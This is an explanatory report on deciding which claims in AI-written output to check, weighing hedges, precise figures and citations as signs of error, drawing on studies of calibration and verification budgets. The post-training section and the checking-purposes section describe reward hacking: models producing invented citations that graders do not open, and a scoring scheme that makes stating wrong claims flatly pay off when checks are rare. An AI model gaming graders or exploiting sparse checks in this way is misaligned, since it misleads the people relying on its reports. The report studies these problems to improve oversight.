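# Deciding which AI claims to check from how they are worded and sourced

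## The problem of checking more claims than anyone has time for

AI systems write reports, computer code and research summaries much faster than people can verify them, so somebody has to decide which statements to check. For example, a company might ask an AI system for a market report and get back 1,000 factual statements. If one analyst has a week to review the report, she can properly check about 100 of them, and the other 900 will reach the board unchecked. She can't tell in advance which statements are wrong, but she can see that some include the word "probably", some give a figure to a decimal place, and some have a footnote. This report is about how far such wording and sourcing can help her choose which statements to check.

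Some invented numbers will make the problem easier to handle. Suppose the report hedges 200 of its claims, meaning that it weakens them with words such as "probably" or "it appears", and states the other 800 flatly. Of the hedged claims, 30% are wrong, which makes 60. Of the flat ones, 5% are wrong, which makes 40. Six terms come up again and again:

- A *claim* is one statement in an AI's output that can be true or false and that someone can check by itself. "The market grew 4.2% in 2025" is a claim.
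- A *check* is a costly examination that establishes, with some error rate, whether a claim is true or supported. Looking up the growth figure in the official statistics is a check.
- The *verification budget* is the number of checks, or hours of checking, available for a batch of claims. Here it is 100 checks.
- A *surface feature* is a property that a reader can see in the text of a claim without checking it, such as a hedge, a precise figure or a citation. The decimal point in "4.2%" is one.
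- The *base rate* is the share of all claims in a batch that are wrong. The report has 100 wrong claims in 1,000, so its base rate is 10%.
- *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a signal ranks a random wrong claim above a random right one, ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. If the analyst treats every hedge as a warning, her signal ranks the wrong claim higher in 51% of such pairs and ties in 43%, for an AUROC of about 0.72.

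### Three purposes of checking

The obvious reason to check is to catch errors before they do harm. For that, the analyst should spend all 100 checks on hedged claims, where she will find about 30 errors. A hundred flat claims would yield about 5. (Harm complicates this. A hedge warns the reader, so an error without one may do more damage, and if it does more than six times as much, the flat claims become the better place to look.)

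She may instead want to know how many errors the report contains, for example to decide whether the company should use it. Scaling the 30 errors up to the whole report would give an estimate of 300, when there are only 100. For a better estimate, she should pick her 100 claims at random from all 1,000. She will find only about 10 errors, but the error rate in her sample will usually be within six percentage points of the rate in the whole report.

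Even a random sample with no errors needs careful interpretation. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates what passing a partial check implies about a whole document. In its example, a reviewer checks 5 claims from a document of 40, 2 of which are false, and misses both errors about 76% of the time. If half of all documents are sound and the other half contain two false claims each, a reviewer who wants to be 80% sure that a document that passes is sound must check 5 claims in a document of 10, but 40 in a document of 80. Padding a report with true statements therefore makes it more likely to pass and makes a pass weaker evidence that the report is sound. The model assumes that a check never errs, so a pass is even weaker evidence if the reviewer overlooks things.

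Checks can also change how the AI system writes its next report. Suppose its developer scores the system on the analyst's findings, giving one point for a flat claim that nobody refutes, minus seven for a flat claim that a check refutes, and zero for a hedged claim. Stating a wrong claim flatly then raises the score, on average, if the chance of a check is below one in eight (at one in eight, 7/8 × 1 − 1/8 × 7 = 0). Checking one in eight of the 800 flat claims would take 100 checks, which is her whole budget. If she checks only hedged claims, the system earns a point for every wrong claim it states flatly.

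| Where the 100 checks go | Errors found, on average | Errors this would suggest in the whole report (true number: 100) | Chance of a check for a flat claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged claims only | 30 | 300 | none |
| All claims, by lot | 10 | 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Flat claims only, by lot | 5 | 50 | 1 in 8 |

Tax authorities have long faced part of this conflict. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of audit at the US Internal Revenue Service. The agency audits about 15,000 returns a year, chosen at random within classes of taxpayer, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationwide. It audits other returns because they look risky, to recover money, and leaves those out of its estimate of misreported income. The paper uses past audit data to simulate auditing only the returns with the highest predicted payoff.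 Revenue held up well in the simulation, but estimates of total misreporting were substantially wrong. Choosing even a few returns at random greatly reduced the error.

One recent proposal for AI companies combines all three purposes. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) want independent auditors to question developers orally about work that AI did for them, to see whether any human understands it. The auditors would choose some cases that show signs of risk, because random selection is slow to find rare failures. If 5% of cases are bad, it takes 45 random audits to have a 90% chance of finding at least one. The auditors would choose other cases at random to follow trends, and report the two groups separately. Bodkin and colleagues also expect developers to take more care because they might be audited. Nobody has tried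 the scheme yet.

### How post-training works

Whether checks can influence an AI system's later claims depends on how developers train it. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. At that stage, it mostly continues the text it is given rather than answering questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a large model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continues a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a treaty on plant varieties.

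Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and Lambert divides it into three methods. Instruction tuning teaches the model the format through examples of requests with good answers. Preference tuning moves it toward answers people like, which Lambert describes as largely a matter of style. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can test the result.

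In preference tuning, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts from an answer's text how well raters would like it. They then adjust the language model to make well-liked answers more probable and disliked ones less so (*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). A rater's choice can reflect only what the rater noticed, so a footnote the rater didn't open can influence the choice only by being there.

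Automatic graders can replace human raters. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual scoring method. Each question has a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. An AI grader decides yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights for every "yes" divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose the rubric for a medical question gives 5 for naming the right drug, 3 for citing a guideline and −4 for a dangerous dose. An answer with the right drug and no guideline earns 5/8. Adding a citation raises that to 8/8, and if the grader doesn't look up the guideline, an invented one earns as much as a real one.

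The trainer has the model write several answers to each question, scores them all, and shifts the model toward those that scored above the group's average. Over many questions, the model produces more of whatever the grader rewards, including what the grader rewards by mistake. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model learns to score well on the training measure while doing worse at what that measure is meant to assess. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

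A weak grader does not necessarily ruin the model it helps train. Plesner and his co-authors trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions with graders of varying quality. Two low-cost choices of grader came, on average, within one to three points of the best grader they tried, although one very weak grader left the smallest model worse than before training. However, frontier AI models scored the results, and they may share the low-cost graders' weaknesses. If the graders and the scoring models all favored answers with citations they had not opened, the scores would not reveal it.

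### Where the question comes from

AI safety researchers described a version of this problem in 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five research problems concerning accidents caused by AI systems, and calls one of them *scalable oversight*. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. The owners want an office they would be happy with after inspecting it closely for a few hours, but nobody has hours to spend on every training run. The trainers therefore rely on quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible, which "don't perfectly track what we care about". Someone reading a report can use hedges and missing citations in the same way, as quick but imperfect signs of which claims to check.

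"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed studying learners that see their true reward only some of the time, either at random or when they ask for it. It suggested a first experiment with the reward shown on a random 10% of attempts, the same proportion as checking 100 of 1,000 claims. The hope was that a learner could use a few thorough inspections to work out which easily observed signals to trust, and when. The paper also described how such signals can fail. A robot can make a floor look clean by sweeping dirt under the rug, and one rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision.

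Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, later used "scalable oversight" for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. This shifted the emphasis from the shortage of time described in 2016 to the difficulty of the work being checked. In 2026, Bodkin and colleagues returned to the shortage of time, arguing that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight well before the output becomes too hard for experts to follow.

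Their evidence comes from open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Excluding accounts that submit changes in bulk by automation, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. Yet among changes where the researchers found no trace of AI use, the share that got a formal human review held steady at about 80%. The drop in comments suggests that reviewers paid less attention, but it doesn't measure attention directly and may partly reflect cleaner or wordier code. The pattern fits the prediction in *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) that once decisions far exceed reviewers' capacity, approval continues as a formality based on "proxy signals rather than understanding".

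In software security, AI models report possible flaws faster than people can check them. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, keeps a public count of the possible security flaws that its models report in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 there were 37,966. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Each check takes substantial work. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the reviewer reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report to the people who maintain the software. The programme gives priority to flaws of high and critical severity, so the 94.2% describes only the findings that people chose to examine. The share of real flaws among the 31,590 findings that the firms have not reviewed could be higher or lower.

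Automation helps less than one might think. According to *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), the share of output that gets checked equals the share that machines can check (formally written proofs, for instance), plus the remainder multiplied by the fraction of it that people have capacity to check. If software could verify 200 of the market report's 1,000 claims and the analyst checked 100 of the other 800, the checked share would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125, or 30%. If the report were twice as long and the analyst could still check only 100 claims, the share would drop to 25%.

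The analyst therefore has to choose what to check, and there are respectable arguments for opposite choices. Common sense and some mathematics support checking what looks doubtful. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, proved that even a weak signal can multiply what a small amount of checking achieves, though in a setting where nobody manipulates the signal. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) likewise argues that scarce human checks should go to research that is uncertain, consequential or neglected. But the same paper warns that polished prose and citations are now easy to produce and so are a weaker sign of reliability, which is a reason to check what looks best. If the wording of claims stays as it is, the analyst should start with the 200 hedged ones. If the wording shifts in response to what she checks, or if training has already shifted it toward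 whatever pleased a hurried grader, more of the errors will be among the unhedged, precise, well-footnoted claims she would have been most inclined to skip.

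## Hedging as a sign of error

In the invented market report, a hedged claim was six times as likely to be wrong as a flat one, which made the analyst's first choice easy. Real hedges are weaker evidence of error. In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), a hedged answer was only 1.6 times as likely to be wrong as an unhedged one, and most wrong answers had no hedge. How useful hedges look depends partly on how researchers define them, and their definitions differ considerably.

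### What counts as a hedge

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, trace the idea of hedging to two linguists. George Lakoff described hedges in 1973 as words that make things fuzzier or less fuzzy. Bruce Fraser later described them as a way for speakers to signal how far they commit themselves to a statement. Someone choosing claims to check needs a narrower definition, in which a hedge is a word or phrase, attached to a particular claim, that weakens commitment to the claim without changing what a checker would look up. In "The market probably grew 4.2% in 2025", "probably" is a hedge because a checker would look up the same growth figure without it.

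People often run hedges together with other signs of uncertainty:

- *A confidence figure given on request.* A user asks how sure the model is, and it answers "85%". The figure exists only because somebody asked for it.
- *Declining to answer.* "I don't know" makes no claim about the market, so it leaves the analyst nothing to check.
- *Internal uncertainty.* This is a property of the model's computation, and the text doesn't show it. Researchers estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to its next words, or by asking the same question many times and seeing how often the answers agree.

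*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares the visible forms of hedging using short stories that either settle a yes-or-no question or leave it open. When a story leaves the question open, a model can answer with "might", say that it doesn't know, or give a low score on a scale from 1 to 5.

These signs don't perform equally well. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions in seven languages to measure calibration, meaning how closely a stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Next-word probabilities did best and requested percentages did worst. Hedges, the only one of these signs that most readers of a finished report have, fell in between.

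The definition also has to handle routine disclaimers. "This report is not investment advice" applies equally to all 1,000 claims, so it can't help anyone choose among them. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), which includes automated tests of how models express confidence, sensibly counts hedges and disclaimers separately. A caveat on a single answer can be routine too. When Sadi and colleagues asked models about everyday hazards such as mixing bleach and ammonia, 90.8% of the answers included a safety warning. A broader definition would count all of these as hedges. The grading instructions in *Jagged Judges* (2026), for instance, treat counterarguments and caveats as hedging and rate the response as a whole. That suits a test of whether a model will argue one side of a case, but it doesn't help the analyst identify which sentence to doubt.

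"Studies suggest" is harder to judge because it makes two claims. "Studies suggest that remote work raises productivity" states flatly that such studies exist but hedges on whether remote work raises productivity. That hedge is often not very informative. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that hedges were nearly ubiquitous in most of the academic fields it covered. A model that summarizes such papers faithfully will keep their hedges.

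Hedges can be harder to identify in claims about probability. "The central bank puts the chance of a recession at 30%" contains no hedge, because the 30% is part of the claim to check. Adding "I think" would hedge it. "A recession is likely" is ambiguous because "likely" may report a forecast or express the model's own doubt. The analyst's best course is probably to treat it as a forecast and compare it with published ones, although she will have to guess what odds "likely" stands for. Terranova and colleagues asked people to mark the lowest and highest confidence that various phrases conveyed. For the English phrases, the two marks were 23 percentage points apart on average. A researcher who co-wrote a study of words such as "maybe" and "probably" reported in Fortune (2026) that chatbots often use them for different odds than people do. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) treats putting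 a probability into words as a separate skill to test.

### Five models and 142 questions

Sadi and colleagues pre-registered their study, filing their hypotheses and analysis plan before they scored any answers. They took 142 factual questions from public test collections, 78 on general knowledge and 64 on specialist subjects, mostly medicine and popular misconceptions. Each question came in two forms, such as a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of and the same question without his name, "Of which tribe was this chief?"

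Five open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered both forms: Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and two versions of Gemma (3 27B and 4 31B). Their instructions were to be accurate and concise, and didn't mention confidence. The models answered almost every complete question. When the key detail was missing, they asked for it or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. That left 1,169 attempted answers.

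Two of the authors then sorted the wording into three levels. "Hedged" covered phrases such as "I think" and "might". "Qualified" covered words such as "likely" and "generally", and also any plain statement. "Assertive" covered words such as "definitely". The middle level includes both "it was likely the Apache" and "it was the Apache", so the study treats some answers as unhedged that most people would say contain a hedge.

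Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. A hedged answer was wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for an unhedged one. Hedging is therefore some evidence of error, but 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, and the AUROC was 0.56, only slightly above the 0.50 expected from guessing. The AUROC is low because, in a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, either both or neither would be hedged about 70% of the time, so hedging couldn't distinguish them.

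At the study's rates, about 171 of every 1,000 answers would contain a hedge, and 109 of those would be wrong. Of the 829 without a hedge, 333 would be wrong.

| Where the checks go | Checks | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers, by lot | 100 | 44 | 398 |
| Hedged answers only | 100 | 64 | 378 |
| All answers, by lot | 171 | 76 | 366 |
| Every hedged answer | 171 | 109 | 333 |

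An analyst who checks 100 answers finds 20 more errors by picking hedged answers than by picking at random, with almost no extra effort. But she runs out of hedged answers after 171 checks, when 333 of the 442 errors are still there. She can't treat the unhedged answers as safe, because four in ten of them are wrong.

The problem is clearest in questions with a missing detail. A model that answers "Of which tribe was this chief?" has to guess which chief the user means, and 52.0% of answers to such questions were wrong, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. But wrong answers to the incomplete questions contained a hedge only slightly more often than wrong answers to the complete ones (27.3% against 22.3%), a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers stated an assumption or noted that something was missing.

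A question's subject predicted errors at least as well as hedging did. Models got 57.4% of specialist questions wrong and 34.0% of general ones, a gap almost as wide as the one between hedged and unhedged answers. Nearly half the answers concerned specialist subjects, so subject also flags far more answers than hedging does. A similar calculation gives it an AUROC of about 0.62. The choice of questions may explain some of this, because more than half of the specialist ones came from a collection designed to make models answer wrongly.

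It is unclear how far these results apply to a real report, because the test was small and used short factual answers. The models also had reasoning switched off or set to its lowest level, and a model that works through a question at length might detect its own uncertainty more often. Across the five models, the share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

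Both raters also marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, although the rubric counted them as abstentions. Before the analysis, the authors audited the labels with help from an AI system and changed 247 of them. The raters also agreed poorly on hedging at first, and agreed perfectly only after rereading the definitions and scoring that column again. The authors published the original label for every answer they changed in the audit, so others can check their decisions, but a replication with new raters would be more reassuring.

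The error rate of 44% is also far higher than most people would accept in a market report. Suppose only 10% of the claims were wrong, as in the invented report, and models hedged right and wrong claims at the same rates as in the study. Then about 20% of the hedged claims and 9% of the others would be wrong. Checking 100 hedged claims would find about 20 errors, compared with 10 for claims picked at random, but three-quarters of all the errors would still be among the unhedged claims.

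### Whether hedge words follow internal confidence

A wrong claim may lack a hedge because the model had no internal sign of trouble, or because it had one that didn't affect the wording. In May 2024 a search engine told users to add glue to pizza sauce. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) says it was repeating a forum joke, even though the model behind it had the knowledge to reject the claim. Pham Van and Tran reproduced the problem by giving models a set of facts in which they had replaced the right answer with a wrong one. On questions that a Qwen model could answer correctly by itself, it gave the right answer only 8.2% of the time after reading the altered facts, even when it was allowed to use its own knowledge.

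In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) directly studied the link between hedge words and internal confidence. They told 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. They then asked each question again several times and measured how often the new answers contradicted the original sentence. If a model writes "perhaps" in sentences that its other answers contradict 30% of the time, then "perhaps" counts as 70% confidence. This method is generous to the models, because a model could use "perhaps" quite differently from a person and still do well, as long as it used the word consistently.

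Most of the models didn't do even that very well. The average confidence behind each hedge differed little from one hedge to another, with a spread of only about 8% of the average for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16% for GPT-5. The meaning of a hedge also changed with the subject. For GPT-5, the confidence that Liu and Cohan worked out for a hedge was off by 11 percentage points on new questions of the same type and by 26 on questions of other types. Larger models used each hedge more consistently than smaller models did, but their confidence varied less from one hedge to another.

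Most models kept their hedges in roughly the same order from one type of question to another, but much of that consistency came from counting "no hedge" as one of the options. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.86 with that option and 0.39 without it. The presence of a hedge therefore carries some information, and much more than the choice of hedge does. The analyst can sort claims into hedged and unhedged, but ranking "possibly" below "probably" isn't worth much effort.

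Longer reasoning doesn't seem to fix this. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) studied seven models in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, most of them trained to write out their reasoning before answering. An AI judge scored how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. One small DeepSeek model scored 0.67 on legal questions and got 76% of them right. On a very hard expert exam, it scored 0.68 but got 6% right. The scores describe the reasoning, not the final answer, but a reader checking the reasoning for signs of doubt would have learned almost nothing about which set of answers to trust.

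Internal confidence is hard to measure, which limits what any of these comparisons can prove. Gani and colleagues estimated it in three ways, which gave averages of 0.61, 0.70 and 0.82 for another model on the same exam. Liu and Cohan measured it by agreement between repeated answers, but a model that makes the same mistake every time looks confident by that measure.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number has its own problems. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared requested confidence with internal estimates for 30 models. The two were only weakly associated on average, but the association was stronger on easier questions and for stronger base models (the versions before post-training). Models trained to follow instructions often reported higher confidence, and their figures were less well calibrated.

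### Results on frontier models

The evidence on leading models is patchier. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had models answer three sets of factual questions and converted the wording of each answer into a confidence score. They concluded that most leading models of the time, GPT-5 among them, did poorly when nobody asked them to hedge. The detailed results show how much depends on the questions:

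| Model | Question set | AUROC, no request to hedge | AUROC, told to hedge when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | SimpleQA | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 mini | NQ-Open | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 mini | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | SimpleQA | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| gpt-oss-120b | NQ-Open | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| gpt-oss-120b | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The same model, gpt-oss-120b, went from slightly worse than guessing to moderately useful depending on the question set. It was also one of the five models in *Wrong with Confidence*, so the 0.56 found there shouldn't be taken as a constant. The scores count a refusal to answer as zero confidence, though refusals don't help an analyst reading a finished report. This scoring may explain part of GPT-5 mini's good result on SimpleQA, a set of hard questions that it answers correctly only about a fifth of the time.

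Telling the models to hedge when unsure improved every score in the table, and it takes little effort to include that instruction when commissioning a report. (Developers can also train models to state calibrated confidence.) Asking for a percentage worked even better in most of these cases, although Terranova and colleagues found percentages the worst calibrated. Both results can hold because calibration and ranking are different. A model that gives "95%" for every right answer and "90%" for every wrong one is badly calibrated, but it ranks its answers perfectly, and the analyst needs only the ranking to decide where to start.

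A more recent study suggests that an answer's text contains much better signs of error than its hedges. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read a question and an answer and predict whether the answer is right. The training material came from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. On 1,953 test answers, the small model reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.61 for the confidence that the answering models stated when asked. It still reached 0.80 on GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the small model was trained.

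Hayes and colleagues then deleted the hedge words from the answers, and in another test added extra ones. Neither change moved the AUROC by more than 0.02. The predictor evidently relies on other things, such as the difficulty of the question and the content of the answer. This doesn't prove that hedges are useless alone, since a predictor that uses many clues can make up for losing one. But Hayes and colleagues note that it performed worst on the hardest tests, where even right answers tend to hedge. It also works on whole answers. When they tried it on single steps of reasoning, which are closer in size to the claims an analyst checks, it scored 0.53.

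Sadi and colleagues counted unprompted hedges by open models, but none of these studies does the same for the strongest models of late 2026. Those newer models may well hedge more usefully, though the nearest evidence, from GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gives no particular reason to expect it.

### Elaborate prose and empty hesitation

A model's writing can also sound thoughtful about uncertainty without identifying anything uncertain. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by other human writers and 75 by four models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). It separated words that tie a claim to evidence or limit its strength from what Bakhshi calls performed hesitancy, which sounds uncertain but does neither. For example, the "may" in "Sleep deprivation may impair memory" limits the claim, but saying that a matter is complex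 or "remains an open question" often doesn't limit any claim.

The models' essays contained about 11 instances of performed hesitancy per 100 sentences, twice as many as either human group. The models used genuine markers at a rate between those of the experts and the other writers. They also used more rhetorical devices. Groups of three parallel phrases appeared about seven times per essay, compared with fewer than four for the experts. Bakhshi combined these counts into a score by multiplying rhetorical devices by performed hesitancy and reducing the result where genuine markers were common. The models scored 0.017 and the experts 0.009, with no significant difference among the four models.

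Bakhshi takes this as a sign that the models' rhetoric goes beyond their evidence. The study supports a more modest conclusion, because he didn't check whether any of the claims were true or what evidence stood behind them. He also used an AI system to do the labeling and didn't fully compare its labels with human judgment. And the models were told to "engage honestly with uncertainty", while the human writers were not. Bakhshi thinks this instruction probably reduced the empty hesitation, but it could just as easily have produced some of it.

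The analyst should still count only the hedges that apply to a particular claim. A sentence saying that the market's future is complex and contested contains nothing she can look up, and if she counts it as a hedge on the growth figure next to it, she may check that figure for no good reason.

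## Specific detail as a sign of knowledge or of invention

Neither "The market grew in 2025" nor "The market grew 4.2% in 2025" is hedged, but the second is more *specific*, meaning that it rules out more possibilities. A figure with a decimal place suggests that the writer has seen the data, but a model with no data could produce the same figure because market reports usually contain figures like it. The analyst therefore needs to know whether she can skip precise claims or should check them first.

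### Measuring specificity

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure how specific a claim is. To score "Alan Turing was born in London", they remove the name and count how many people the rest of the sentence fits. Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, 20,313 of them born in London. The score is 1 − log(people who fit) / log(all people), or about 0.39 here. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores 0.28. "Is a person" fits everyone and scores 0, while a description that fits only one person would score 1. Wikidata doesn't list everyone, so the scores are approximate.

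A claim can be specific without containing a number. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had photographed one nearly two decades earlier. Goren and his co-authors point out that the claim would have been true without the word "first". Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost roughly $100 billion in market value as the mistake drew attention.

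Long sentences can be vague. "Over the course of 2025 the market continued to develop in ways that participants will have noticed" rules out almost nothing. Decimal places can mislead too, since "between 1.37% and 9.82%" leaves more outcomes open than "about 4%". A very specific claim may also be hard to check. If a report states that the chief executive decided to sell while alone in her office on the morning of 3 March, perhaps only she could confirm it.

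Vague wording also differs from a hedge, because it changes what the analyst has to look up.

### Why detail makes a claim less probable

The case for distrusting detail starts from the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Adding a detail to a claim never makes it more probable, and usually makes it less so, because whenever the detailed claim is true, the vaguer version is true as well.

Adding detail to a statement can't make it more probable, but people often judge as if it does. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda to 142 students. She was 31, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students then chose which of two statements was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the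 second, apparently because the added detail fit the description.

Tversky and Kahneman checked whether the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. They added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to that statement, and 57% still rated the detailed statement as more likely. When they asked which statement people would bet on to win $10, 56% picked the detailed one. Training helped, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the mistake.

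Knowing the subject didn't protect people either. When physicians assessed which symptoms a patient was likely to have, on average 91% of them wrongly judged an unlikely symptom together with a likely one to be more likely than the unlikely symptom alone. An analyst who knows her market well could likewise find an invented figure more convincing than a vague statement because the figure fits what she expects.

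### Why detail can still be evidence of knowledge

The conjunction rule compares a claim with a vaguer version of itself, so the analyst can't use it to decide whether to check "The market grew 4.2%" or "The largest supplier is German". It also applies only when the evidence is the same for both versions. Tversky and Kahneman made up the detail about feminism, so the students could learn nothing about Linda from its presence. In a market report, the writer chose to include the detail, and that choice may be evidence that the writer knew it.

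The argument for trusting detail goes as follows. People who know a subject can usually supply details. People who don't know it have to leave the details out or invent them, and inventing them is difficult or risky. Details therefore come mostly from people who know. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, shows what this depends on:

odds that the writer knows, given the detail = odds beforehand × (how often a knowing writer gives such detail ÷ how often an inventing writer does)

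If writers who know their subject give exact figures six times as often as writers who are making things up, an exact figure makes the odds that the writer knows the subject six times as high. If both groups give exact figures equally often, the odds don't change.

The analyst is looking for errors, though, and some guesses are correct. By the conjunction rule, a vague guess is more likely to be correct than an exact one. Suppose a report has 1,000 claims, of which the writer knows 900 and guesses 100. All the known claims are correct, and 60% of them are exact. All the exact guesses are wrong, and half of the vague guesses are correct.

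Suppose a consultant gives exact figures in only 10% of her guesses, because she could lose her client over an invented one. A language model gives exact figures as often in guesses as in well-founded claims, so in this example 60% of its guesses include one.

| | Consultant | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claims | 550 | 600 |
| Exact claims that are wrong | 10 (1.8%) | 60 (10%) |
| Vague claims | 450 | 400 |
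| Vague claims that are wrong | 45 (10%) | 20 (5%) |
| Errors found by checking 100 exact claims | about 2 | 10 |
| Errors found by checking 100 vague claims | 10 | 5 |

The analyst should start with the vague claims when checking the consultant and with the exact claims when checking the model. In this example, vague and exact claims are equally risky when about 41% of a writer's guesses are exact. Exact figures can therefore be a warning sign even if writers give them less often when they are guessing than when they know the answer.

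Language models can probably invent details easily. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the same date three times and told to answer only if it knew. The model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong.

*PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies which found that models are more likely to invent information about things that rarely appear in their training text. In its own tests, models treated rare concepts much as they treated nonexistent ones. An exact figure for a small regional supplier therefore deserves more suspicion than one for the national economy.

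### Making models less specific when they are unsure

Detail would be a better sign of knowledge if models left it out when guessing. Researchers have tried to achieve this with several systems that rewrite a model's doubtful claims in vaguer terms.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, treat a claim as a commitment to a set of possible worlds. A vaguer claim allows more worlds, and declining to answer allows all of them. Their method asks a small Llama model the same question 100 times and groups the answers by meaning. It starts with the most common answer and adds the others in order of how close they are to it. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often than 2019. GPT-4o then writes a claim to cover each set, so "2020" might become "2019 or 2020".

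Jiang and colleagues used half of their questions, whose right answers they knew, to decide how vague the claims should be. They worked out how many of the 100 answers a claim had to cover to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. They then used a statistical test to make it likely that the limit would hold for similar questions. It did hold for the other half, on two collections of questions, but one collection was so hard that the limits allowed 55% to 95% of answers to be wrong. Simply telling the Llama model to be less specific worked poorly, because the model tended to replace names with "someone" or "something".

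Goren and colleagues adapted the idea to longer texts. Their system splits a draft into single claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. For every doubtful claim, the model writes a series of vaguer versions, and the system keeps the most specific one that passes a confidence threshold. They compared this method with deleting doubtful claims, using five models, including GPT-5.2. When both methods kept the same amount of information, vaguer wording gave an average error rate about 21% lower than deletion on biographies and 13% lower on questions about other subjects.

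The analyst could ask the model to match its level of detail to its certainty when she commissions the report, but that probably wouldn't work as well. When Goren and colleagues gave models this instruction from the start, error rates were 10 to 12 percentage points higher than with the full method, for the same amount of information.

*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each claim in an AI's answer against evidence, then keeps it, makes it vaguer or deletes it. If the evidence shows that an agreement was made in Geneva but not when, the system keeps the city and drops the year. In the main test, GPT-5.4 wrote answers containing 11,705 claims, and the evidence supported 92.3% of them. After editing, 11,085 claims remained, of which 98.65% were supported. The number of unsupported claims fell from about 900 to about 150.

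Judging by the published figures, the system deleted 620 claims and made only about 260 vaguer. A simpler version that could only delete removed 882 claims and reached 98.77% support. Vaguer wording therefore saved about 260 claims that the simpler version would have deleted, which is useful but a small share of the total.

An analyst can put more trust in a report's exact claims if the report has been through a process like this. A vague claim among exact ones then suggests that the model lacked evidence for the detail, although the claim may well be true. But these methods depend on how well the system judges its own claims, and Goren and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong claim can pass through unchanged if the model is confident about it.

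### Claims too vague to be wrong

Claims can also be too vague. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims at different levels of confidence. At a high confidence level, it changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to a claim that he was born on "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". It is hard to see how anyone could refute or learn anything from that claim.

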